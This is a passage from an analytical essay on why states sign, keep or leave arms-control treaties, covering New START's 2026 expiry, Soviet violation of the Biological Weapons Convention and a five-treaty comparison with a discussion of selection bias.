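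New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. As the new deadline approached, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes him calling the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, given China's build-up and Russia's stock of shorter-range weapons. Russia replied that any wider limit should include Britain and France.

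By a crude measure, China's growth has hardly changed the value of a limit to the United States. If influence were proportional to total warheads, an increase in China's stock from 620 to 1,000 would lower the American share of American, Russian and Chinese warheads only from about 0.46 to 0.44. DiNanno's argument is stronger if the United States believes it may have to deter Russia and China at once, because an equal ceiling with Russia would leave fewer American weapons to spare as China's arsenal grew.

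No binding agreement had replaced New START by late November 2026. The American and Russian armed forces agreed in February to restore high-level contacts, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said both governments saw the need for early talks. He also said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. In August, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cited a source who said that no dialogue was taking place and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

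Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the United States for the failure to extend New START. In the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), he said the United States had declared itself ready to use its spare nuclear capacity. The United States does have stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, which would give it an early advantage in an open race and a reason to let the limits lapse, but Gatilov was presenting Russia's case.

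The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November set no limits either. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with it. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect the arms control dialogue to resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

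It is too early to say whether an arms race has followed the end of New START. Fakti's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* cites SIPRI estimates that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, while the American number stayed at about 1,770. That increase came before the treaty expired. A total above the treaty's limit of 1,550 does not prove a violation, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

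### The Biological Weapons Convention

A treaty can also outlast a serious violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had a large biological weapons programme until President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and American officials feared that cheap biological weapons would mainly help weaker states. Because the United States had little to gain from a biological arms race, it gave up little by joining a ban, even one that a rival might break.

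The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used medical research as cover for weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

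The usual deterrents to cheating, detection and retaliation, were both weak. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look much alike from outside, so the chance of detection was low. Even if the United States had found proof, it had no wish to resume its own programme, so the Soviet Union had little to lose. Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat scientist who emigrated, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, they may have thought they were already in an open race.

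The convention has been in force for more than fifty years, longer than any of the four treaties that ended. Yet it never constrained the Soviet Union, which was legally obliged to follow it, so how long a treaty lasts is poor evidence of restraint.

### What the five cases have in common

| Treaty and years in force | Who was ahead at signature | What the sides expected from racing | What the limit did to the lead | How soon a breach would be visible | What had changed by the end |
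|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1923–36 | United States in industry, Britain in ships | American success if Congress paid, at great expense to Britain and Japan | Parity with Britain; five to three over Japan, with weaker American bases | Early for battleships, late for overweight cruisers | Japan wanted parity, and Congress had authorised more ships |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | United States in technology | No effective defence for either side | Equal numbers of sites, with research still open | Years before a working defence | Russia was weaker, and small states had missiles |
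| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Soviet Union in numbers | A numerical lead that brought little safety | Removed it | Early until 2001, late afterwards | China and others had such missiles, and Russia had reportedly cheated |
| New START, 2011–26 | Neither clearly | High costs, with Russia losing ground at first | Equal ceilings | Early until 2020, less certain afterwards | War in Ukraine and a larger Chinese arsenal |
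| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 to the present | United States, until it gave up its programme | Little for the United States, more for the Soviet Union | Equal ban, which the Soviet Union ignored | Possibly never | Still in force |

In several of these cases the side that was ahead accepted equal terms, apparently against the theory, but it had reason to expect less from a race than its lead suggested. Congress might not have paid for American battleships, missile defences didn't work well enough in 1972, and the Soviet lead in medium-range missiles had provoked a more dangerous American deployment. The relevant p is the chance of getting something useful from the race, which can be low even for a side with more weapons or better engineers.

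The ability to detect cheating affected how well states complied with a treaty more than how long it lasted. States kept limits most reliably when rivals could count the weapons. Known or suspected cheating mostly involved things that were hard to observe, such as a cruiser's weight, a missile's range or the purpose of a laboratory. One exception was the huge radar that the Soviet Union built in plain view at Krasnoyarsk, in violation of a treaty, and later gave up.

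None of the four expired treaties ended in a sudden breakout. Japan gave two years' notice, the United States twice gave six months' notice, and everyone had known New START's final date for five years. In each case, at least one government valued the freedom to build weapons more than it had when it signed. Countries outside the treaty were a large part of the reason in the three nuclear cases. When an outsider's arsenal grows, a limit becomes less valuable to both members, even if neither has gained on the other. The running example has only two sides, so it cannot represent this effect directly.

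### How much weight the comparison can bear

Signed treaties are a selected sample. Suppose leaders' chances of winning are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and each leader is offered an equal ceiling. With the example's costs, only those with a chance below 0.72 accept, about 44% of the total. A study of only the signed treaties would include only leaders who accepted equality, and their average chance of winning would be 0.61, compared with 0.75 among all leaders.

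Failed proposals and talks therefore matter as much as signed treaties. They include the Baruch Plan, the naval building holiday that Churchill proposed and Germany rejected, and the 1927 cruiser talks. A list of mostly expired treaties also overstates how often treaties end. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, is still in force. The five cases are better evidence of what happens to limits after governments sign them than of which leaders will sign.

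It is also hard to establish what governments believed about their chances. Anyone who knows that Japan left in 1934 can pick an estimate of its chances that makes leaving look sensible. The evidence is best for 1921, because the decrypted instructions, written before anyone knew the result, show what Japan would accept. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, where the account of Russia's decision comes from Russia's opponents, and for the Soviet biological programme, where much of the evidence comes from defectors. For New START, the evidence is mostly public statements by officials defending their own side.

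If a government left a treaty because it expected to gain from building weapons, it should have built them after leaving. Japan laid down the first of its giant battleships in 1937, and the United States began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004. Both cases fit the explanation, but they show only that each government wanted the weapons, not how likely it thought it was to win.

Domestic politics is the most serious rival explanation. Assassinations and purges in Japan removed or silenced people who supported the limits, though their reasons for signing in 1922 were no weaker than before. American exits also followed party lines. Republican presidents left the ABM and INF treaties and let New START expire. Trump had pushed during his first term for a treaty that included China, while Biden agreed within weeks of taking office to extend New START for five years without conditions, though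 the balance of forces can't have changed much in those weeks.

The theory can explain some of this, since a legislature that won't pay for ships lowers its country's chance of winning. But the theory is no longer useful if every change of government counts as a change in p. A more useful test is whether political opponents at home agreed that circumstances had changed, even when they disagreed about leaving the treaty. They did in two cases. Clinton wanted to amend the ABM Treaty before Bush left it, and the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty before Trump withdrew. Military changes made those treaties harder to maintain, and domestic politics had more to do with when and how they ended. The Japanese case is less clear, because the people who had judged the limit worth keeping no longer had any say in the decision.
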